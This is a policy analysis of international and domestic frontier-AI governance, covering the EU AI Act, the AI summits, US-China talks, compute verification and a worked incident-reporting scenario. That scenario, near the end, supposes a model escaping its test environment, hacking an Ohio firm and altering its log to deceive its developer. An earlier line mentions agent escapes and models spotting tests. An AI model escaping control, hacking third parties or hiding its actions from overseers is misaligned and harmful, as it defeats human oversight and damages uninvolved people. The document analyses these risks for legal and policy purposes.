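Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set standards that companies follow worldwide. The effect is direct when a company applies EU rules everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several. It is indirect when foreign governments then adopt similar laws, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply. Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* gives five conditions for the effect, which frontier AI only partly meets.

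| Condition | Frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A large market | Met: few developers would willingly give up European customers |
| The capacity to enforce | Partly met: strong powers, a small staff and no finished case |
| Strict rules | Met: few other jurisdictions require developers to evaluate and mitigate |
| Targets that cannot move away | Partly met: customers stay in Europe, but a developer can delay or withhold a product |
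| Conduct that is costly to vary by market | Met for the model itself; not for documents, filters or release dates |

The last condition is the most disputed, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides in their study of middle powers. They attribute to Christoph (2026) the view that AI differs from data protection. On this view, companies that rebuilt their data systems to meet the EU's privacy law had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that follows them for Europe also follows them elsewhere.

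Both views can be right about different measures. If a developer removes information about dangerous viruses from its training data, American and European users get the same altered model, because training a second one would cost about as much as the first. A filter that screens users' requests is a separate program, so the developer can switch it on only in Europe. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough. If the EU makes a demand after training, the developer is more likely to add a filter for Europe or delay release.

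Anthropic has a single compliance framework for several regulators, and OpenAI asked California to accept the EU's Code. Both examples show that developers prefer one standard, but they are weaker evidence of the EU's power, since several developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed. No developer appears to have publicly changed a model worldwide because the AI Office told it to.

The evidence that companies withhold products is older and clearer. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta refused to license its Llama models that process images to people and companies based in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models. Both cases show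 that a company can offer a model to most of the world while delaying or withholding it in the EU. But the main issue in both was privacy law, so neither shows that the AI Act's safety duties lead companies to withhold products.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is weaker evidence, because the company gave it only to selected partners in any country.

### Pressure from Washington and from industry

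The US government has openly opposed European digital rules. In April 2025 its mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital laws he considered discriminatory. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that a better deal on steel and aluminium would depend on softer digital rules.

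In mid-2025 more than 100 technology firms, many of them European, pressed for a delay. They included Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no stopping of the clock, no grace period and no pause, according to a Reuters report carried by myportal.gr's *EE*. That September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had become the EU's economic agenda, called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI systems.

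Virkkunen still opposed a delay that month, even though the Commission was considering one, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included the delay. Its AI provisions have been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
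|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

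The pattern suggests that European concerns mattered more than American ones. The US government had objected to the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies, but the Omnibus left those rules in place and slightly widened the AI Office's role. The delay instead helps thousands of businesses that make or use high-risk systems, including European manufacturers, banks and hospitals. These businesses had also complained that the technical standards they needed for compliance were not ready, and the Commission's original proposal tied the delay to those standards.

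American pressure may still have contributed. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the EU had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. American companies also sell high-risk systems, so the EU could conveniently offer a delay it already wanted as a concession in trade talks. But European manufacturers and politicians had asked for the delay themselves, so it would probably have happened even under a friendlier American president.

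Pressure from other governments could affect enforcement of EU rules more than their text, because the Commission can drop a case without explaining itself or asking Parliament. So far it has still been willing to confront American companies. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over its Grok chatbot under the EU's law on online platforms, and in July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the EU's law on digital markets.

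In her annual address in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the AI Act and said it gave Europe standing to lead international work on AI risks, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). A decision not to open the planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would be better evidence of American influence than the Omnibus is.

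### Countries without a frontier developer

Smaller markets have much less bargaining power. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks, and requires large foreign providers to name a local representative. Its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That gives a frontier developer little reason to comply, though it might do so to keep its Korean customers or protect its reputation.

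Schwab and colleagues examined how common such binding rules are in twenty jurisdictions, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya, Britain and the EU itself. Between June and July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and serious-incident reporting. They recorded a subject as missing only after a full search, and asked outside experts to check for gaps.

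Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three subjects, and eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision on every subject. Most of these provisions are not in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions target uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so regulators mostly have to wait for someone to misuse it.

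These counts measure activity better than strength. A sentence in a national strategy can count as much as an enforceable ban, and the sample includes France and Germany, which the EU's AI Act already binds. The study is also a working paper that relied on AI models to extract much of its data. But its main result, that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, does not depend on how the researchers weighted provisions.

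Anton Leicht, a critic discussed in the study, thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers. In his view, such regulation was always marginal and is now counterproductive. He cites the AI Act's repeated delays and the political fragility of enforcement against American companies. He also thinks middle powers' reflex to seek sovereignty in AI is misjudged and leaves them on a "permanent periphery". He would have them govern how hospitals, banks and public bodies use AI, since those organisations are within their reach.

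Leicht is right about most countries acting alone, because a developer can leave a small market without losing much money, while a hospital has to stay. But the delays he cites affected the EU's high-risk rules, while its rules for frontier models took effect on time. The EU is also the only member of the sample whose market is large enough to make leaving expensive, so its success or failure would be little evidence of what Chile or Kenya can achieve. Even so, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers.

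Schwab and colleagues think middle powers can close many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement, and can build the testing and reporting systems that any agreement would need. Cooperation could also give these countries information they have no power to demand. Von der Leyen has promised to work with Canada and Britain on evaluating models and warning of dangers early. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. A Canadian official might therefore one day read test results that Canadian law could not have forced a developer to produce.

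## How international commitments become domestic rules, or fail to

International forums can set governments' agendas, get experts to agree on facts, define terms, exchange test methods and record promises, but they can't fine an AI developer, inspect its servers or stop it from releasing a model. The promises they record become enforceable against a company only when a legislature or regulator with power over it turns them into legal duties.

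Definitions pass into law most easily. In November 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its definition of an AI system to a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and California's SB 53 all use nearly the same words. Legislators had little reason to object, since a definition by itself puts no burden on companies and a shared one makes it easier to comply in several places. Legislators have been slower to adopt promises of restraint, which do burden companies.

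### What became of the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard was enough, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

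METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft, so the summit deadline probably mattered. Others, including Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, missed it without penalty.

Governments then required such documents by law, or made them part of the accepted way to meet a legal duty. But the idea was older than the summit.

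| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first scaling policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework |
| February 2024 | Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California, with a duty to write a safety protocol |
| March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the AI Act, including its duties on systemic risk |
| May 2024 | Companies sign the Seoul commitments |
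| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline expires |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice, which asks for a safety framework |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| March 2026 | New York replaces most of its RAISE Act with California's wording |

California would probably have considered such a duty without the Seoul commitments, because SB 1047 was introduced three months before them. SB 53 and the commitments both refer to risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and internal governance, but this is weak evidence that Seoul influenced the law, because the earlier company policies had already dealt with most of these subjects.

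The Seoul commitments more likely contributed by leading companies that had no framework to write one. By the time California's legislature voted on SB 53, most large developers had less reason to oppose a duty they already partly met. The commitments are more closely linked to the EU's Code. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when facilitating such codes, and drafting began four months after the Seoul summit.

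Most of these rules left out the Seoul promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous. SB 53 doesn't contain it, and New York dropped its own release ban. The EU Code comes closest. Its signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable, but each company largely writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Seoul commitments therefore influenced publication requirements much more than limits on release.

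### The summits after Seoul

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The agenda has since changed with the host. Britain called its meeting a "safety" summit, France called the one in Paris an "action" summit, and India hosted an "impact" summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

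More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, again including the United States and China. Companies made commitments there to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments are useful but don't follow up on those made in Seoul. The summits have no permanent secretariat to check whether companies kept their earlier promises, so outside groups such as METR do that work.

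The wording of declarations also makes them easy to sign. Natorski finds that they repeatedly pair AI's opportunities with its risks and treat its spread as inevitable. Governments can therefore quote the same declaration to support either strict rules or no rules.

### Agreeing on facts and test methods

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety. The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition after supporting the first.

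The UN has since created a similar body with a wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution scheduled the dialogue's first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Under its terms, the panel is to produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and cover only non-military AI.

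The Assembly created the panel without a vote. When it appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can work without American approval, but the US government may give its conclusions less weight, and American companies hold much of the evidence it needs.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together testing institutes to run joint exercises. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members, and took its current name in December 2025. China is not a member. The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking in several languages. The exercises are mainly meant to improve testing methods, because testers who word their prompts or score the answers differently can get different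 results from the same model.

Test methods could reach domestic law more directly than a summit declaration. The European Commission's AI Office takes part in the network and can fine developers, so a method the members develop together may later support a finding that a company's own tests were inadequate.

### Company reports and a treaty

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct for advanced AI developers in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima Process. The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025, and twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took part in the first round. Participants answer the same questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident handling, which makes their practices easier to compare. But the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, and companies don't have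 to take part.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the only international treaty devoted to AI in general. It opened its framework convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the start of 2026, it still lacked those ratifications.

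Even if the convention were in force, it would do little to restrain frontier developers. Each party must apply it to public authorities, but can choose whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or address their risks another way. The convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. These limits made the text weaker than many campaigners wanted. The negotiators accepted them partly to keep the United States involved, but the United States has not ratified the convention.

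China has promoted a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and its founders signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. That agreement is its main output so far, but the organisation may appeal to developing countries that the G7 and the institute network leave out, particularly if it offers training or access to models.

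### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of their current series in September 2026, as part of wider trade talks. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) places the meeting in New York on 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the follow-up will also go through the trade mechanism. This gives the AI talks a regular schedule, but it also means either side can trade a safety measure for a concession on another issue, such as tariffs or chips.

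On 25 September, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News.

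The summer's escapes by AI agents show why the American and Chinese governments need a channel. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before that happens.

The White House announcement left out most of the details officials would need to use the channel. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology outlet, noted that the announcement gave no start date and did not define an incident or specify what information the governments would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, also asked "who sits at each end".

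A US-China channel for sharing information about AI incidents would also depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government must first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. This reverses the usual order, because the domestic rules must be in place before the international commitment can work. California already requires such reports, but Congress has not passed a national equivalent.

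Chinese negotiators reportedly wanted to settle such details in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three topics for the November dialogue: a shared scale for grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for China and other countries in AI discussions (华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account also called for reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report. In the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

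It is not clear whether the formal exchange due by November took place. Before he left for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The presidents discussed AI there on 19 November, and United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next formal round would follow on 27 November. By early December, neither government appears to have published an account of that round or announced that the incident channel was working.

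After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not run major operations by itself. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It mentioned preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower and clearer point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

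Neither the US nor China has explained how it would monitor their new understanding on military AI, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They would also have to decide what human involvement means. For example, a commander could approve a whole operation and leave each strike to software, or could be required to confirm every target.

Relations soon became tenser. On 30 November, US departments warned American companies about growing risks in China, which called the warning a smear. Beijing had already described the new American limits on renting chips abroad as "economic coercion". Trump and Xi still expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

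### Why negotiators can promise so little

The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with foreign governments at one level and need approval at home at the other. That approval may be a formal vote in the legislature, or the support of a party, ministry or industry that the leader depends on. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval a country's "win-set".

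A lasting agreement between the United States and China must fall within both countries' win-sets, the sets of agreements that each could get approved at home. Adding more countries can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. A declaration that more than 80 governments and organisations can accept will therefore usually be vague or ask for little. Negotiators can widen the overlap by adding benefits such as chips or lower tariffs, but these may also face domestic opposition.

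About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in February 2025, but the United States refused. President Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order three weeks earlier, on his first day in office, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States could have signed the declaration without the Senate's consent, but doing so would have contradicted the position its government had just taken at home.

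Putnam's model only partly explains this refusal, because Vance seems to have opposed the text himself rather than been blocked at home from signing it. The model better explains why the Biden administration's promises did not last. The administration had supported the safety agenda at Bletchley and Seoul through executive action, which the next president could reverse alone.

Britain also refused to sign, but for different reasons. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The US government thought the text went too far, so any revision the French hosts made to satisfy one government would have made it less acceptable to the other.

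A binding treaty would be harder to approve in the United States, where it needs 67 votes in the Senate, up to 11 more than the Democrats will have from January 2027. A president can make some agreements without that vote, but would need Congress to create most new duties for companies. Domestic legislation can therefore help negotiators. If Congress required frontier developers to report incidents, an American official could promise to share those reports with some confidence that they would exist.

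Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could try it first. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and they need Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign powers. California could still exchange information or sign a non-binding memorandum, as it has with Chinese bodies on climate change.

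China's leaders have no independent legislature that could reject an agreement, but they do have companies and ministries with competing interests, and a policy of relying less on American technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Many forums without a hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no agreed hierarchy. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of rules on plant genetic resources, where trade, farming and environmental bodies all claimed a role. The AI forums fit the definition, and the two leading AI powers don't take part in the same ones.

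| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Network of testing institutes | Member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against appointing its members | Supported it |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory |
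| G7 code and OECD reporting | Member of both bodies | Member of neither |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a signatory | Founder and host |

Critics, including Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that such arrangements let powerful states choose the forum that constrains them least. When one body becomes inconvenient, a powerful state can move the issue to another or create a new one. Smaller states find it harder to follow, and the coalitions they built in the old forum lose much of their value. The United States has behaved somewhat like this on AI, opposing the UN panel while negotiating directly with China.

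Robert Keohane and David Victor took a more favourable view in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), arguing that a loose set of institutions could adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty, and that states could move ahead on one problem while disagreeing about another. There is evidence for this too. The OECD opened its reporting scheme in the same week that the United States was preparing to reject the Paris declaration, and several companies published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul even though the agenda had moved away from safety.

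Benvenisti and Downs's criticism is less persuasive for AI at present, because there are no strict international rules for governments to escape. Closing the weaker forums would not lead the United States to move to a stronger one. Having many forums still causes problems, since a small country can't send experts to all of them, and companies can present participation in a voluntary scheme as a substitute for regulation. The danger Benvenisti and Downs describe would become much greater if one forum adopted duties that frontier developers found expensive, because governments could then use the other forums to avoid those duties.

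Keeping several forums has preserved discussion and technical work, but there is little sign so far that it has made any government accept a limit on frontier AI that it would otherwise have rejected.

### What a binding agreement would have to verify

Governments would be reluctant to restrain their own developers unless they could check that rival governments were doing the same. Few are ready to supply the evidence needed for such checks. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent of them had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in cross-border information sharing and joint exercises.

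Belfield proposes building verification around computing power. Each government would require developers to announce large training runs and owners of big data centres to send usage reports to auditors. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor these national systems and eventually send inspectors. States without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips.

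Belfield suggests tracking the chips by giving each one a unique identity in a registry, recording every transfer and checking a random sample. An auditor could also send cryptographic problems to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor could detect this without seeing the company's data or code.

The size of a frontier training run makes it easier to detect. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 29,000 Nvidia H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. The chips and the rest of the data centre would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from an electricity company or a satellite. But 29,000 is only about 3 percent of the number of H200s and similar chips the United States had approved for sale to China by May 2026. If a registry omitted a few percent of the world's AI chips, an entire frontier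 run could therefore go unrecorded.

Counting chips will reveal less if developers learn to train frontier models across many small sites. Inspectors would also need another way to verify agreements about developers' behaviour, such as a promise to test models for dangerous capabilities. They would have to see the test results, and probably run some tests themselves, without giving a rival government access to the weights.

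Access to chips is a strong incentive for countries that can't make their own, but a weaker one for China, which is building a domestic supply. China would probably demand looser export controls and the right to inspect American data centres in return, but Congress is moving to tighten those controls. Belfield himself expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

The reported Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be harder to verify than a limit on training. Either a human or software can choose targets for the same drone, and an inspector could not tell which by counting its chips.

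## What one serious incident triggers in each jurisdiction

When a developer's model breaks into another company's systems, several governments may require a report, each with its own deadline, recipient and definition of a reportable incident. A hypothetical case shows how the rules combine.

In March 2027 a San Francisco developer with $2 billion in annual revenue is testing a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It plans to release the model in America and Europe the next month. On day 0 its engineers find that the model has left the test environment and entered the systems of a logistics company in Ohio. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $2 million. Some of the engineers who built the model work in New York. The developer already sells other models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

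By March 2027 the EU AI Act and all three state laws will be in force. Illinois's SB 315, one of the three, takes effect on 1 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so its answers assume that Congress has enacted it as introduced and its reporting duty has begun.

### What the American texts count as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. It can be any of the following:

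- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The first and third categories require an injury, and the second requires a catastrophe. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is 500 times the loss in Ohio.

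Whether the developer must report the incident therefore depends on whether the model deceived it. The developer need not tell any of the three states if the model got out through a network connection that staff had left open, but it probably must report if the model altered its activity log to hide what it was doing. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to do that. It is harder to judge whether the altered log shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable engineers could disagree, and a company that would rather not report can use that doubt to justify staying silent.

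The FRONTIER Act removes most of this difficulty. The definition in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* has the same four categories but does not require an injury for theft of weights or loss of control. The Ohio break-in would probably be reportable with or without deception. The developer's best reply would be that it never lost control because it could have shut the model down at any moment.

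A second House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would also send reports of safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Under the bill text from Rep. Moran's office, the department would decide by regulation which models and developers are covered, so it is not yet clear whether this incident would have to be reported.

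### The EU's definition was written for systems

The AI Act's reporting duty depends on Article 3(49), which defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
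- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act treats a model as a component, essentially a set of weights, and a system as something that puts a model to use. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but never adapted the definition of a serious incident, which was written for systems. Even for systems, DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

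The word "system" is probably a smaller problem than the list of results, because a model connected to tools and running in a test environment is arguably a system already. The logistics company is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, so $2 million spent cleaning up servers may not qualify. On a literal reading, the developer has no obligation to the AI Office.

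The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including "(self-)exfiltration" of weights and cyberattacks. The Institute argues that the prefix "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This does not fully establish that attacks on third parties are covered, since a model that copies out its own weights is breaching its developer's security. The Institute's argument from the purpose of the reporting rules is stronger. The AI Office needs these reports to supervise systemic risks, the Code tells signatories to manage risks that include cyber offences by a model, and EU courts interpret a provision in light of its objectives as well as its wording.

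For a signatory, the Code is clearer than the Act. It calls for a report if a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which fits the Ohio case if the breach was serious enough. But neither the Code nor the guidelines can settle whether the Act covers a model that has not yet reached the EU market. The developer would still be wise to report, because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

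### Recipients, deadlines and penalties

| Rule | Is the Ohio case reportable? | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same test | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million; $3 million for a later violation |
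| Illinois SB 315 | Same test | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act and Code | Disputed under the Act; probably yes under the Code | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days under the Code | $60 million (3 percent of turnover) |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably yes | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

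The Under Secretary would be a new officer who also writes the Act's rules, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

Now suppose that the engineers find the altered log on day 0 as well, so that every rule plausibly applies.

| Day | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning to police or another suitable authority under the state laws, but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
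| 3 | Reports to New York and to both Illinois recipients; report to Commerce under the FRONTIER Act |
| 5 | First report to the AI Office under the Code |
| 15 | Report to California |
| 33 | Update to the AI Office if the incident is unresolved, then at least every four weeks |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Final report to the AI Office |
| 1 January 2028 | Annual summaries from California and New York |
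| 1 January 2029 | First annual summary from Illinois |

If the engineers discovered the altered log only on day 6, the state deadlines would be counted from that day and would fall on day 9 in New York and Illinois and day 21 in California. The Code's five days would still be counted from day 0, when the developer learned of its model's involvement.

The states require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act requires much the same information and leaves the rest to regulation. The Code calls for the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's role and the developer's response, followed by a root cause analysis.

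The public would probably learn nothing from these reports until the states' anonymised annual summaries appear. California's summary goes to the governor and the legislature. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* confirms that the legislature receives it. The AI Act's confidentiality rules bind EU officials. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential reporting channel, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

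None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the company in Ohio, although other laws or a contract might. If the company learns of the incident another way, it can file a report, because all three states accept reports from the public. Officials must review reports from developers but don't have to review those from the public.

### Changing one fact

**The model is only for internal use.** If the developer never intends to sell the model, the duties in California and Illinois stay the same, because their definitions do not depend on release. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not depend on release either. The EU duty probably would not apply, unless a model already on the European market was also involved. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at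 least partly in that state, so it would not apply to an internal model built and run entirely in California.

**A person dies.** Suppose the Ohio company dispatches ambulances and a patient dies because of the break-in. All three states would then require a report even if the model deceived nobody, because loss of control caused a death. In the EU, the argument about property would no longer matter, but the argument about unreleased models still would. The deadlines would hardly change, since the Code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the shorter limit would still apply.

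This variation exposes a gap in the states' 24-hour rule that the drafters can hardly have intended. The rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death, but loss of control counts as one only once it has injured someone. If the model is out of control in the dispatch system but has not yet injured anyone, the developer may have no duty under these laws to warn anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer.

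**The victim is in Germany.** The American duties don't change, because none of the definitions mentions where the victim is. The Commission has a stronger case, because the escape now affects the EU market, the test one of its officials has proposed. If the model reached personal data, the Commission could also argue that the incident infringed obligations protecting fundamental rights.

The German company would have its own reporting duties. Under EU data protection law, it would have 72 hours to notify a regulator of a personal data breach that puts people at risk. If the EU's cybersecurity directive covers its sector, it must also send the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. German officials could therefore hear of the attack from the victim before the AI Office hears of it from the developer.

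**The developer is below the revenue line.** With $400 million in revenue, the developer must still report to all three states. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of SB 53, describes the duty as applying to "any frontier model developer", and Morrison Foerster reads New York's law the same way. The developer would not face the state penalties, which apply only to large developers. The reporting duties under the FRONTIER Act and EU law also have no revenue threshold, and the maximum EU fine would be €15 million.

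### What the overlap costs and gains

In the case with the altered log, five offices would receive a report under the laws in force by March 2027: one in New York, two in Illinois, one in California and the AI Office. Writing nearly the same paragraph for three states takes little effort. The 72-hour deadline is more of a burden, because the people who understand the incident are also the ones trying to contain it. Their account on day 3 may contradict the one California gets on day 15. The state laws let developers amend reports, and their bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake should not lead to a fine.

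Confidentiality is harder to manage because officials in both states can share incident reports. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but must first "strongly consider" risks such as the loss of trade secrets. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), New York's office may send a report to other governmental entities at its discretion and may, but need not, consider those risks. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public records law, but it cannot control what a federal agency or another state must disclose. A developer that wants to keep a security flaw secret therefore has to plan for the least protective office that might receive the report.

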